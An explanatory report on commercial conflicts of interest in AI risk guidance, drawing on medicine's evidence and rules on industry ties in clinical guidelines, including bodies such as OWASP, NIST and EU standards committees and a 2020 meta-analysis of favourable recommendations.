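# Commercial conflicts of interest in AI risk guidance and how medicine handles them

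## What a conflict of interest is and who writes AI risk guidance

AI risk guidance is any document that tells others how to assess or reduce a risk from artificial intelligence, such as a guideline, a ranked list of threats, a technical standard or a code of practice. Companies that build AI systems, or sell protection for them, write much of this guidance, fund some of it and lend staff to groups that draft the rest. They also gain or lose depending on what it recommends. Medicine has had a similar problem for decades, because many of the experts who write prescribing guidelines have financial ties to drug companies. Medical researchers have measured how strongly such ties are associated with particular recommendations, and medical bodies have tried rules against them. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI guidance, so most of the terms and numbers used here come from medicine.

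### Primary and secondary interests

The usual definition comes from *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article by Dennis Thompson of Harvard University in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes it as defining a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as a patient's welfare or, for AI guidance, the safety of the people a system could harm. A secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain, most obviously money, but also promotion, recognition or favours to friends or students. Policies concentrate on money mainly because officials can measure it and write fair rules about it, not because it corrupts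 people more.

In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, adopted a similar definition with one helpful change. Under the wording in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, circumstances are a conflict if they put professional judgement at risk of undue influence. A person can therefore have a conflict even if money has never affected their judgement. Thompson (2009) argued in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that when a gift does determine a judgement, what has happened is worse than a conflict of interest and needs another name, such as negligence, scientific misconduct or perhaps bribery.

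People who hear that they have a conflict often reply that they would never let money sway them. They may be right, but nobody else can check. An inquiry into motives would be intrusive and would seldom settle anything, and the people concerned do not always know their own motives. In a 2002 survey of guideline authors, which the National Academies' *Conflicts of Interest and Development of Clinical Practice Guidelines* describes, 7 percent thought that their own industry ties had influenced their recommendations, while 19 percent thought so of their co-authors. (More than half reported no process for disclosing ties, so some were probably guessing about their colleagues.)

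Most people who rely on expert advice do so because they cannot judge it themselves, and those who can may only manage it after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with decent reasons on both sides, so readers have little to go on except trust in whoever made them. An expert with a conflict of interest who says "judge my decision, and leave my finances out of it" is therefore asking for something readers often cannot do.

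*A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* (Xun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a conflict of interest as an interest that one could expect to unduly affect a person's judgement. A cancer specialist who owns shares in a shipping company has a financial interest, but not a conflict when advising on chemotherapy. All 54 of the reviewed guideline manuals that had a conflict-of-interest policy required disclosure of interests, but only 19 defined a conflict.

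Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson judges by how likely the interest is to sway the decision and how much harm would follow if it did. The interest is more likely to sway the decision when the gain is large relative to normal income in the profession, the tie is long and close, and the person has more freedom to decide. The harm depends on what is at stake and how far the effects spread, and is smaller when independent reviewers can overrule the decision. By this test, a company's long-standing adviser who helps to rank threats by discussion has a more severe conflict than someone who once gave a paid lecture and now applies a fixed scoring rule.

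### Why drug companies care about clinical guidelines

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for patient care, based on a systematic review (a structured search and appraisal of the relevant studies) and a comparison of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Doctors consult guidelines when they choose a treatment. The National Academies note that guidelines may also influence which services health insurers cover and how others assess the performance of doctors and hospitals. A recommendation to use a company's product can therefore both increase prescriptions and lead insurers to pay for it.

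Yet companies seldom write clinical guidelines themselves. In March 2009 the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a US government database, held 2,343 guidelines. For-profit organisations had produced 21 of them, and medical specialty societies 959. Companies mostly have to influence guidelines by funding those societies and paying the experts on their panels.

Outside interests can also affect guidance written by governments. In 1995 the US Congress nearly ended funding for the federal agency that then produced medical guidelines, after back surgeons who disliked its advice on low back pain lobbied against it. The agency survived under a new name and stopped writing guidelines.

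### From evidence to recommendation

The route from a pile of studies to a recommendation has several stages, and a commercial interest can enter at each one.

A conflict of interest can influence guidance from the choice of question onward. A medical society that needs industry money may propose topics likely to attract it. The National Academies give the example of a guideline on how to use a product but not on whether to use it. An AI equivalent would be advice on how to filter the inputs of a customer-service chatbot that doesn't address whether the chatbot should have access to customers' accounts. Such advice could be entirely accurate and still omit that question. The body that sponsors the guidance usually also appoints the panel that decides what it recommends, so a conflict at this stage can affect who makes every later decision.

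Next the panel, or a contractor, gathers the evidence. In 2008 a systematic review of a complex clinical topic could cost $300,000 to $350,000 or more. Groups that can't afford this use staff and volunteers, whose reviews vary a good deal in rigour. The available evidence may also already be biased, because companies can delay or suppress studies with unfavourable results for their products.

Somebody then has to judge what the evidence means. The National Academies cite a study of meta-analyses (which pool the results of several studies) of blood-pressure drugs. Meta-analyses with financial ties to a single company were no more likely to report favourable results, but they were more likely to draw favourable conclusions. Some panels take precautions against this. For the European guideline *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, which its sponsoring societies approved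 in November 2025, nobody extracted data from or assessed the quality of a study they had co-written. Many panels also rate the evidence by fixed rules, most often the GRADE method.

The vote that follows matters because evidence rarely dictates a recommendation by itself. Panels differ on who may vote. The *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society* barred members from voting if they declared a tie to the maker of a relevant drug or device, or to its competitor, or if they had written a paper used as evidence. Keeping a conflicted person out of a particular discussion or vote is called recusal. The encephalitis panel relied on disclosure. Its members heard about each other's relevant conflicts before a discussion, and the panel saw no need to stop anyone from voting.

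Publication is the last stage. Even a company that pays only to spread a finished guideline can influence which recommendations doctors hear about, and how often.

### Who issues AI risk guidance

AI has no single counterpart to the specialty society. At least five kinds of body publish guidance.

Volunteer security projects are the most open. OWASP is a nonprofit that has long published free lists of common security flaws in software. Its OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), whose sponsors include security vendors, publishes a "Top 10" of security risks in applications built on large language models. Under the project's *Project Governance*, anyone may join and make proposals. Members make most decisions by "lazy consensus", waiting at least 72 hours and treating silence as agreement. When a matter goes to a vote, only the project's board, core team and initiative leaders have binding votes.

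Government institutes also write guidance. In the United States the main one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. The department later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, told it to develop guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards and make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. In September 2026 an executive order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), and the centre is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government".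 NIST also asks the public to comment on its drafts, such as a classification of attacks on AI systems that it released on November 9 and that is open for comment until December 18 (NIST, 2026). Companies that can pay staff to read such drafts probably have an advantage.

In Europe, standards committees write much of the detail. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that write technical standards, and in May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU has officially published the reference of a harmonised standard, products that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law. In September 2025, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into who sits on the AI standards committee. The opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice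 that harmonised standards form part of EU law even though private bodies develop them.

Regulators also issue codes of practice, which tell companies how they can meet a legal duty. The EU's code for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is the best-known example.

Finally, companies set up their own forums, such as the Open Secure AI Alliance, which moved to the Linux Foundation in September to build shared, open defences for AI systems (Linux Foundation, 2026). Companies also make joint promises. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House unveiled an accord with the industry the same month, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Where a government has that preference, voluntary guidance replaces some of what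 law would otherwise require.

These bodies borrow from one another. The *AI Exchange*, a separate OWASP project with 384 pages of advice, says it shaped both the international AI security standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the AI Act. A slanted recommendation in a volunteer document could therefore end up in a standard with legal force, where few readers would know where it came from.

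### Which way each company's interest pulls

In medicine, the direction of the bias is usually easy to guess because a drug company wants doctors to use its drug. AI guidance involves several kinds of companies that want different things.

Take a panel that has to write advice on prompt injection, which is input that makes a language model act in ways its operator did not intend. An email might contain hidden instructions for the AI assistant that reads it. An AI developer, the company that builds and sells the model, gains from light duties. It would sooner see the advice tell customers to limit what the assistant can do than tell developers to hold back a model until it resists such attacks. (There is an exception. A large developer may welcome a heavy duty that smaller rivals cannot afford.)

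A security vendor has a commercial interest in describing threats as alarming and recommending a product as the remedy. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) explains the OWASP list on the website of Akamai, which sells security services. The article's key points describe the threats, call early detection of attackers' probing critical, and then introduce Akamai's own Firewall for AI. The threat may be as serious as the article suggests, and the firewall may work, but the reader can't tell from the article whether a cheaper measure would work as well.

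Consultants and evaluators, who advise companies on AI risks or test their systems for a fee, depend on repeat business. They benefit from guidance that is complicated enough for clients to need help understanding it, or that requires a new assessment every year. An evaluator whose clients are developers also has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the next contract, an incentive opposite to the vendor's interest in alarm.

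A panel that includes all of these interests could still give biased advice, although the biases might sometimes cancel out. For example, the developer and the vendor could both be content with advice that customers should buy a filter, since the developer avoids a duty and the vendor makes a sale. The customer, who pays for the filter, may not be on the panel.

### Relative risk and confidence intervals

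Medical researchers have tested whether interests like these are associated with different conclusions. They often report the result as a relative risk, which is how often an outcome occurs in one group divided by how often it occurs in another. A value of 1 means no difference. The National Academies describe a 1998 study of review articles on second-hand smoke, in which 94 percent of the reviews by authors with tobacco-industry affiliations concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the other reviews. That is a relative risk of about 7. The association remained after the researchers controlled for the reviews' quality, topic, year and peer-review status.

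Any such figure comes from a limited number of cases, so chance could have pushed it up or down. A confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 guidelines from panels with company ties favour a drug, and 40 of 100 from panels without ties. The relative risk is 1.5, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.0. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference, and the interval excludes it, so "no difference" fits the data poorly. If the researchers had found only 20 guidelines of each kind, with 12 and 8 in favour, the relative risk would still be 1.5, but the interval would run from about 0.8 to 2.9. That interval includes 1, but it also includes large effects, so the result would not show that ties are harmless.

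The interval accounts only for chance. If companies tend to hire experts who already believe in their drugs, panels with ties will favour those drugs more often even if the money never changed anyone's mind. A larger study would just measure that difference more precisely.

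## Three views on companies' part in writing guidance

People would still disagree about how to handle company ties even if they knew how often those ties accompany favourable recommendations. Some would keep anyone with a financial stake out of the decision. Others would let companies take part under supervision, because companies employ or pay many of the people who know the subject best. A third group cares less about who sits on a panel than about the rules it follows and whether outsiders can check its evidence. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form.

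### The 2015 dispute

Much of the argument in medicine centred on the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which in 1984 became the first major medical journal with a conflict-of-interest policy. The policy made authors of research papers disclose their ties to industry. In 1990 the journal barred people from writing editorials or review articles about a company if they had a financial interest in it or in a competitor. In 2002, under a new editor, Jeffrey Drazen, it limited the ban to "significant" interests. In May 2015 it published three essays by its national correspondent, the cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum, who thought that hostility to industry had made sensible regulation difficult. Drazen wrote an editorial supporting her.

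Three former senior editors of the journal, Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell, replied in the *BMJ*, a rival journal. *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* (2015) called the essays "seriously flawed and inflammatory". The legal scholar Robertson (2015), in *The Empire Strikes Back on Conflicts of Interest (COI) in Medicine*, likened them to an artillery barrage. Drazen told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that he had wanted to start a conversation because "right now you can't even mention this".

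The two sides were partly answering different questions. Rosenbaum asked what expertise and collaborations medicine lost because of the rules. Her critics asked whether readers could ever tell a biased expert from an unbiased one, because if readers can't, it doesn't much matter how many experts are honest.

### Exclusion: people with a financial stake should not decide

Steinbrook and colleagues object that when doctors take industry money, nobody else can check whether it had any effect, but they don't accuse these doctors of selling their opinions. Judges step aside from cases they could gain from financially, and journalists are expected to avoid stories they have a stake in. Nobody takes either rule as an insult, so the three editors see no reason for doctors to feel insulted by a similar one. The BMJ's *Are conflicts of interest in medicine so bad?* (2015) gives the same reason for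 the journal's own ban on educational articles by people with conflicts of interest.

The 1990 rule covered editorials and reviews because they contain no new data and depend entirely on the author's judgement about which studies to cite and how to interpret them. Guidance has the same weakness wherever the evidence leaves room for choice.

Dana's *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's 2009 report, describes experiments suggesting that bias is mostly unintentional, which would make good faith a weak safeguard against it. In one, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the papers from a real lawsuit and randomly made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. The pair had to agree on a payment out of a sum of money that shrank the longer they argued. If they failed, a neutral judge's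 ruling set the payment. Before bargaining, each person secretly predicted that ruling and earned money for an accurate prediction.

Everyone therefore had a reason to be objective, but plaintiffs still predicted substantially higher awards than defendants did, and the pairs whose predictions differed most were the least likely to settle. In a later version, participants learned which side they were on only after reading the papers, and many more of them settled. The bias therefore seems to have developed while they read. Teaching participants about the bias beforehand mostly helped them spot it in their opponents.

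The participants in these experiments were negotiating over a lawsuit, so the results don't show how large the effect is among specialists appraising drug trials. But they do suggest that recusal from the final vote may come too late, because a panel member with a commercial tie who has read and summarised the evidence for everyone else may already have passed on the bias.

Dana borrows the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's explanation that people ask whether they *can* believe a claim they like, but whether they *must* believe one they dislike. For example, an adviser to a firewall company might read one test in which the firewall stopped most attacks and another in which it failed. The adviser looks hard for flaws in the second test and finds some real ones. The criticisms are all fair, so a colleague who checked them would find nothing wrong, but the adviser is still biased because they did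 not search the first test as hard.

Professional pride may even make conflicts of interest worse. Sah (2023), in *How Should the US Federal Government Oversee Clinicians' Relationships With Industry?*, recalls that executives of large accounting firms, including Arthur Andersen, told US regulators in 2000 that professionalism kept their staff objective. A year later, Andersen was caught up in Enron's collapse. One scandal proves little about accountants in general, but Sah argues more broadly that people who trust their own integrity accept more conflicts and work less hard to correct for them. Sah recommends "sincere attempts to eliminate" conflicts, with the rules in place before anyone takes a public role.

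Defenders of exclusion have to explain why financial interests should be treated differently from the beliefs and ambitions that everyone has. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, answer that a researcher can sell shares but can't undo years of training, and that company money pushes consistently in the company's favour. It also works as a "megaphone", because a sponsor can fund many people who share one outlook. Bero and Grundy cite Coca-Cola's sponsorship of public health research, which by their account shifted work on obesity from diet towards exercise, though each resulting study of exercise could have been sound.

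In practice, exclusion is usually partial. For a panel that reviews grant applications, Bero and Grundy propose that the chair have no financial conflicts and that fewer than half the members have any. Members with conflicts would take no part in discussing or deciding on the relevant applications. Steinbrook and colleagues would allow research funding from companies and genuine consulting on specific research projects, but they would not let anyone who holds patents on a product, or earns royalties from it, evaluate it.

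As for lost expertise, Kassirer (2011) reports in *What the New England Journal of Medicine did* that when he edited the journal in the 1990s, it sometimes had to go some way down its list of candidates but never had to settle for an author who wasn't expert enough. He adds that someone a little less involved may bring a fresh view. But he is recalling his own policy, and finding one author for an article is easier than filling a panel.

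For AI, the case comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors corporate lobbying. Its complaint led to the European Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards. The group's *Bias baked in* objects that the standards will settle questions that aren't technical. The AI Act, for example, requires the risk that remains in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but doesn't define how much risk that is. An engineer who builds recruitment software may know better than anyone how to measure whether it favours men, but that knowledge gives the engineer no special authority over how much favouritism a society should accept.

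The group also describes how companies can shape a text without outvoting anybody. Drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can send it in. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that such companies "can set the frame". Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. One anonymous participant remembered people from seven countries making much the same point, who turned out to "all have the same line manager". Accounts like this come from interviews with people unhappy about the process, and the confidentiality rules make them hard to check. (Those rules are one of the group's complaints.)

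### Managed participation: companies have the expertise

Rosenbaum's best argument, made in an interview with the newsletter IRB Advisor (*The Doc Who Kicked the Hornet's Nest*), is that a panel that bars people with industry ties will "lose the people who know the most", because companies want the best researchers as collaborators. She added that the people who remain are not a neutral sample, because some of them chose not to work with industry out of distrust and bring that distrust to the panel.

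Rules about money also don't address most other motives. Rosenbaum (2015), in *Understanding Bias*, writes that "we are all biased in countless subtle ways", by fatigue, by institutional norms or by the memory of a patient who died. Researchers can't randomly assign some doctors to want tenure and others to want stock returns, so nobody knows how these motives compare. Policies that single out money because it is easy to count may therefore focus on the wrong motive. The difficulty of measuring these motives is real, but it doesn't show that money is harmless.

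Suspicion of industry funding can also do harm. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave doctors descriptions of trials of made-up drugs that differed only in who had funded the trials. The doctors rated the trials as less rigorous when industry had funded them, according to The New Republic. Patients may react similarly. Rosenbaum told IRB Advisor that she decided to write the essays after new cholesterol guidelines in 2013 recommended statins for more people and critics hinted that money was behind the advice. She studied why patients stop taking their medicines, and feared that some would refuse a useful drug because they thought the system was corrupt. She had also turned down an offer to work with industry to protect her credibility as a writer.

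Other defenders go further. In *Overregulation of conflicts hinders medical progress*, Stossel credits recent medical advances largely to a "harmony of interests" between companies and entrepreneurial scientists, and warns that limits on expert advisory roles may slow progress. He made a similar case in a 2008 debate in the *BMJ*. *Enough conflicts of interest?* (2008), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, reports that 45 percent of 443 voters in an online poll thought the hunt for authors' conflicts had gone too far.

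Mela (2024), in *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, describes three imaginary experts on a food ingredient. The first has built a career on showing that the ingredient is harmful, with public funding and frequent invitations to speak. The second advises food companies for a fee, and the third runs mostly publicly funded trials with some industry support. Only the first declares no conflict, yet that expert has the most to lose if the ingredient turns out to be safe. Mela also doubts that the fee changes the second expert's opinion, since the company may be paying for a view the expert already held.

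That may well be true of the consultant, but a company can still influence who serves on the panel, because its fees and publicity can make a sympathetic expert better known and more likely to be invited.

In AI, the clearest official defence of industry's role comes from the European Commission, in its reply to the Ombudsman. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", it argues, and private companies are the main users of the standards. "The role of the industry is therefore central in the standardisation process." (The Commission and its critics disagree about how many of the committee's members speak for industry.)

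The Commission oversees the committee's work rather than relying on the companies' good faith. Seven of its officials follow the work as observers without a vote. In February 2025 it reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their scope and level of detail. It also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet one of the Act's requirements, partly because its concept of risk differed from the Act's. The Commission will check the final texts before they gain legal effect, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. The EU also pays for the participation of groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment.

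The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that at least one of these checks has worked. But they are better at catching a standard that contradicts the law than one that favours industry where the law is vague. The Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements. If the law requires only that risk be acceptable, a lenient standard and a strict one might both pass.

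OWASP, the nonprofit behind the "Top 10" list of AI security risks, takes money from companies but formally separates it from decisions. The *Become A Sponsor* page says that "Sponsorship does not impact project governance, which remains open and unbiased." Sponsors get their logo on everything the project produces, along with joint webinars and other publicity. Their money helps pay for operations, outreach, and particular projects such as gathering data and research on attacking language models to find their weaknesses. Sponsors' money might therefore affect which risks the project has data on, even if sponsors have no influence over any vote. But volunteers can't run everything for free, and the project says that support from the OWASP Foundation is limited.

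### Method first: bind the panel and open the data

The third view starts from Rosenbaum's observation that everyone is biased, but concludes that all researchers need more scrutiny, whoever pays them. The New Republic argued this in response to her essays. Researchers report only a few of the many decisions behind a published trial's statistics, and readers have to trust them on the rest. If researchers put their data online, anyone could redo the analysis.

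The magazine's account of the painkiller Vioxx shows why this appeals to people. A paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000 reported that Vioxx caused fewer stomach and bowel problems than an older drug. All its authors had financial ties to the manufacturer, Merck. Five years later the journal's editors said the authors had wrongly left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. A reader who knew about the ties would have had a reason for caution but no way to find the missing cases. Open data might have revealed them much sooner, if the authors had included them in what they posted.

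Openness helps outsiders catch a panel's mistakes afterwards, while explicit rules are supposed to constrain the panel as it works. The GRADE method, for example, requires a panel to rate how certain the evidence is and, separately, how strongly the panel recommends an action. Suppose a panel on prompt injection has only two small tests of a filter, both by the company that sells it. The panel can still recommend the filter, but it has to put a low certainty rating next to the recommendation, where readers can see it and ask for the reasons. Without the rule, the panel could confidently call the filter "best practice" and hide how thin the evidence was.

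*Application of GRADE*, a case study whose contributors include three members of the GRADE working group, describes how a panel developed a guideline on cow's milk allergy. The panel's 22 members included allergists, family doctors and patient representatives. Two methodologists with long experience of GRADE led both the evidence review and the development of the recommendations, so the specialists did not have sole charge of either. Panel members also declared their interests in writing and agreed to withdraw from discussions and votes where necessary.

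*Views Towards a Novel Conflict of Interest Management Approach* (Honein-Abouhaidar, El Rayes and colleagues, 2020) concerns the 2017 Canadian guideline on opioids, which sought a voting panel with neither financial nor intellectual conflicts. Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, co-wrote the paper, so people who develop explicit methods evidently still think it matters who sits on the panel.

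Applied to AI security, the argument for open data implies that companies should publish attack records and test results. Outsiders could then check how often prompt injection causes real damage before they accept its place in a ranking. They could also rerun a vendor's test of its own filter. Companies may have good reasons to withhold some of this data, since a detailed record of a successful attack can help the next attacker and customers may not want their incidents made public. But whoever decides what to withhold can influence what the evidence appears to show.

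Even complete data would leave some decisions open. Bero and Grundy point out that a study can meet high methodological standards and still serve its sponsor through the choice of research question. A standards committee also can't use a rating of the evidence's certainty to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. Such decisions require a value judgement, so it again matters who is on the committee.

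### Where the views agree

The positions are closer than the language used in 2015 suggests. Steinbrook and colleagues accept that collaboration between universities and industry can speed up medical progress. Rosenbaum told IRB Advisor that scientists who invent a treatment should usually leave its testing in humans to others. She does not want to abolish oversight. Policy & Medicine's *Reconnecting the Dots* (2015) quotes her first essay on how "to best manage conflicts of interest" while keeping the collaborations.

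Corporate Europe Observatory's formal demands are also milder than its rhetoric. According to the European Commission, the group asked for the names of experts' employers and consultants' clients, public minutes, and a better balance of interests on the committee, but did not ask for companies to leave.

Vikas Saini, president of the Lown Institute, a health policy think tank, disliked Rosenbaum's essays but told CMAJ that drug companies will always need doctors, because doctors control access to patients. In Saini's view, the remaining question is at what stage the two should work together "and under what conditions". A company might reasonably help with an early idea but have no say in designing the trial that decides whether it makes hundreds of millions of dollars. The equivalent in AI guidance might be for a developer to explain how its model works and answer questions, then leave before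 the panel decides what developers must do.

### Five questions that divide them

Most of the remaining disagreement turns on five questions, and evidence can at least narrow them.

1. **Do commercial ties change what panels recommend?** Supporters of exclusion think so, usually without the experts noticing. Their opponents reply that companies may simply hire good experts who already favour the product.

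2. **Is disclosure enough?** Bero and Grundy call it "only a first step", and Sah says its purpose is to identify conflicts so that an institution can act on them. Managed participation leans on it more heavily, because a panel that keeps its conflicted members needs to know what their conflicts are.

3. **Do exclusion and graded evidence lead to better guidance?** A panel without conflicts could be less biased and also less knowledgeable. Kassirer saw no loss of expertise at his journal and Rosenbaum thinks the loss is large, but neither of them compared the quality of the resulting advice.

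4. **Can an independent panel judge evidence that companies hold?** Exclusion and explicit methods both assume that outsiders can see enough to reach their own conclusions. If a developer alone has the test results, an independent panel may depend on the company it was meant to be independent of.

5. **Do medicine's rules fit AI?** They grew up around drugs, where a recommendation usually concerns an identifiable product and many qualified doctors don't work for its maker. AI guidance often has to settle what counts as acceptable risk, and a larger share of the relevant experts may work for the companies concerned.

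## Do commercial ties change medical recommendations?

Medical documents by authors with financial ties to industry recommend drugs and devices about a quarter more often than documents by other authors, though most estimates of this difference are imprecise. Researchers know much less about whether the ties cause the difference, and very few have checked whether the extra recommendations were bad.

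### The 2020 review

Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, pooled the studies that had compared the two groups. They accepted studies in any language and of any design, published or not, and counted both company funding of a document and the authors' own ties to companies. They left out other industries, such as tobacco and nutrition, because the effect might differ there. (The same caution applies to anyone who wants to carry their figures over to AI.)

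The review covered clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces such as editorials, and narrative reviews, which summarise research without a systematic search. The advisory committees included those that vote on whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should approve a drug. The team found 21 eligible studies among 9,973 records and obtained unpublished data for 11 of the studies. The 21 studies were published between 1998 and 2019 and together examined 106 guidelines, 1,809 committee reports, 340 opinion pieces and 497 narrative reviews.

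Not every study reported its results in a form that the team could pool. Those that did gave these estimates for documents with financial conflicts, compared with documents without them:

| Type of document | Documents pooled | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Does the interval include 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | Yes |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | Yes |
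| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | Yes |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | Yes |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | No |

Suppose that 50 of 100 documents by authors without conflicts favour a drug. A relative risk of 1.26 implies that 63 of 100 documents by authors with conflicts would favour it, and the interval for the combined estimate gives a range of about 55 to 72. The estimate for guidelines alone also implies 63, but with a range of about 47 to 85, so the data on guidelines fit anything from a slight shift against the drug to a very large one in its favour. (The sum only works when there is room for an increase. If 80 of the 100 unconflicted documents had favoured the drug, a relative risk of 1.26 would imply 101.)

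All four separate confidence intervals include 1, so a sceptic can reasonably conclude that the influence is unproven. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, an article for users of guidelines, cites the guideline interval and calls the extent of the influence uncertain. The interval for the combined estimate excludes 1, but Nejstgaard and colleagues decided to combine the four types only after they had planned their main analyses, and the types include documents as different as guidelines and editorials.

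Still, all four estimates are in the same direction, and three of them are close together. The team also analysed individual committee members' votes, which gave it far more data. Across 17,816 votes, members with financial conflicts were more likely to vote for approval (relative risk 1.14, interval 1.07 to 1.21). The interval comfortably excludes 1, but the effect is small. If 50 of 100 members without conflicts voted yes, a relative risk of 1.14 implies that 57 of 100 members with conflicts would.

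The estimate for opinion pieces is the largest and the least reliable, because the studies behind it had inconsistent results. The review suggests that opinion pieces may leave authors more room for interpretation than guidelines, which increasingly follow standard methods. That would support the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s old reason for barring conflicted authors from editorials, but the evidence is not very strong, since the estimate's interval runs from 0.91 to 7.55.

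The evidence on non-financial motives is even weaker. One study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening found that panels with a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (relative risk 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). This only slightly supports Rosenbaum's complaint that the rules single out money, because the sample is very small and radiologists also earn money from screening.

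The people who do this research have interests too. Bero has argued in print for treating financial ties more strictly than other interests and co-wrote one of the 21 studies, though the review says that Bero took no part in selecting or assessing studies. On the other side, authors with financial conflicts carried out seven of the 21.

### How common the ties are

A modest effect matters more if most panels are exposed to it. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 12 studies. In most of those that gave an overall figure, between 56 and 87 percent of guideline authors had some company tie. A larger review, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2021), covered 37 studies and 14,764 authors, 45 percent of whom had a tie. The share in individual studies ranged from 6 to 100 percent.

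Some of that spread depends on who convenes the panel. *Prevalence of financial conflicts of interest among panel members*, by Neuman, Korenstein and colleagues, covers 14 national guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol issued in the United States and Canada between 2000 and 2010. Of 288 panel members, 150 (52 percent) had a financial conflict. The share was 69 percent on panels with non-government sponsors and 16 percent on government panels.

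The second figure is probably too low, because four of the six government panels published no declarations and the researchers, who had to search for those members' ties themselves, probably missed some. Among panels that did publish declarations, the gap was narrower, at 46 percent for government panels and 72 percent for the others. Conflicts were also concentrated in one government panel, on cholesterol, where eight of the nine members had them, compared with seven of the 83 members on the other five. Governments evidently can fill a panel with mostly unconflicted doctors, even for diseases that attract a lot of drug-company money, but government sponsorship doesn't guarantee it.

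Newer studies show little sign that the ties are disappearing. Relias Media's *Conflicts of Interest Are Prevalent in Clinical Guidelines* reports that 47.7 percent of authors across ten Infectious Diseases Society of America guidelines disclosed a relationship with a drug company. Murayama's *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among the Authors of the Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2023) found that all 27 authors on Japan's 2020 rheumatoid arthritis guideline had received personal payments, about $3.7 million in total over five years, with a median of roughly $100,000 each. Many prevalence studies count a payment of that size and a single lecture fee equally as "a conflict", although the two are hard to compare.

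Many of the organisations that produce guidelines also take company money. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Stelfox and colleagues, 2016) examined 95 national and international bodies that had posted guidelines in a US government database in 2012. Sixty of them (63 percent) received funds from drug or device companies, and 64 organisations asked for such funds on their websites. So a panel member with no personal ties may still be working for a society that depends on its sponsors.

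Even committee members who represent the public can have indirect ties to drug companies. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 FDA advisory meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took drug-company money. At 11 percent, the group's donors included the company whose product was under review. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

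### Influence or selection

The pooled figures don't rule out the possibility that companies simply hire experts who already favour their products. A study would record a tie and a favourable vote even if the expert favoured the product before the company paid them.

Differences between medical fields can create the same pattern even if ties influence no one's opinion. Suppose two fields have 100 guidelines each (the numbers are invented). In the first, a good new drug has arrived, and 80 percent of guidelines recommend it whether or not their authors have ties. The drug is successful, so its maker pays many consultants, and 75 of the guidelines have conflicted authors. In the second field, the drug is mediocre, 40 percent of guidelines recommend it, again regardless of ties, and only 25 have conflicted authors. Across both fields, 70 of the 100 conflicted guidelines are favourable, compared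 with 50 of the 100 unconflicted ones, which gives a relative risk of 1.4.

Researchers call this confounding, and it is the main weakness of the 2020 review. Fifteen of the 21 studies did not adequately account for it. Some, for example, compared documents about different cancer drugs, or about one drug in different groups of patients. Nejstgaard and colleagues used GRADE to rate the certainty of their own evidence as "low" or "very low", depending on the document type and the version of the method.

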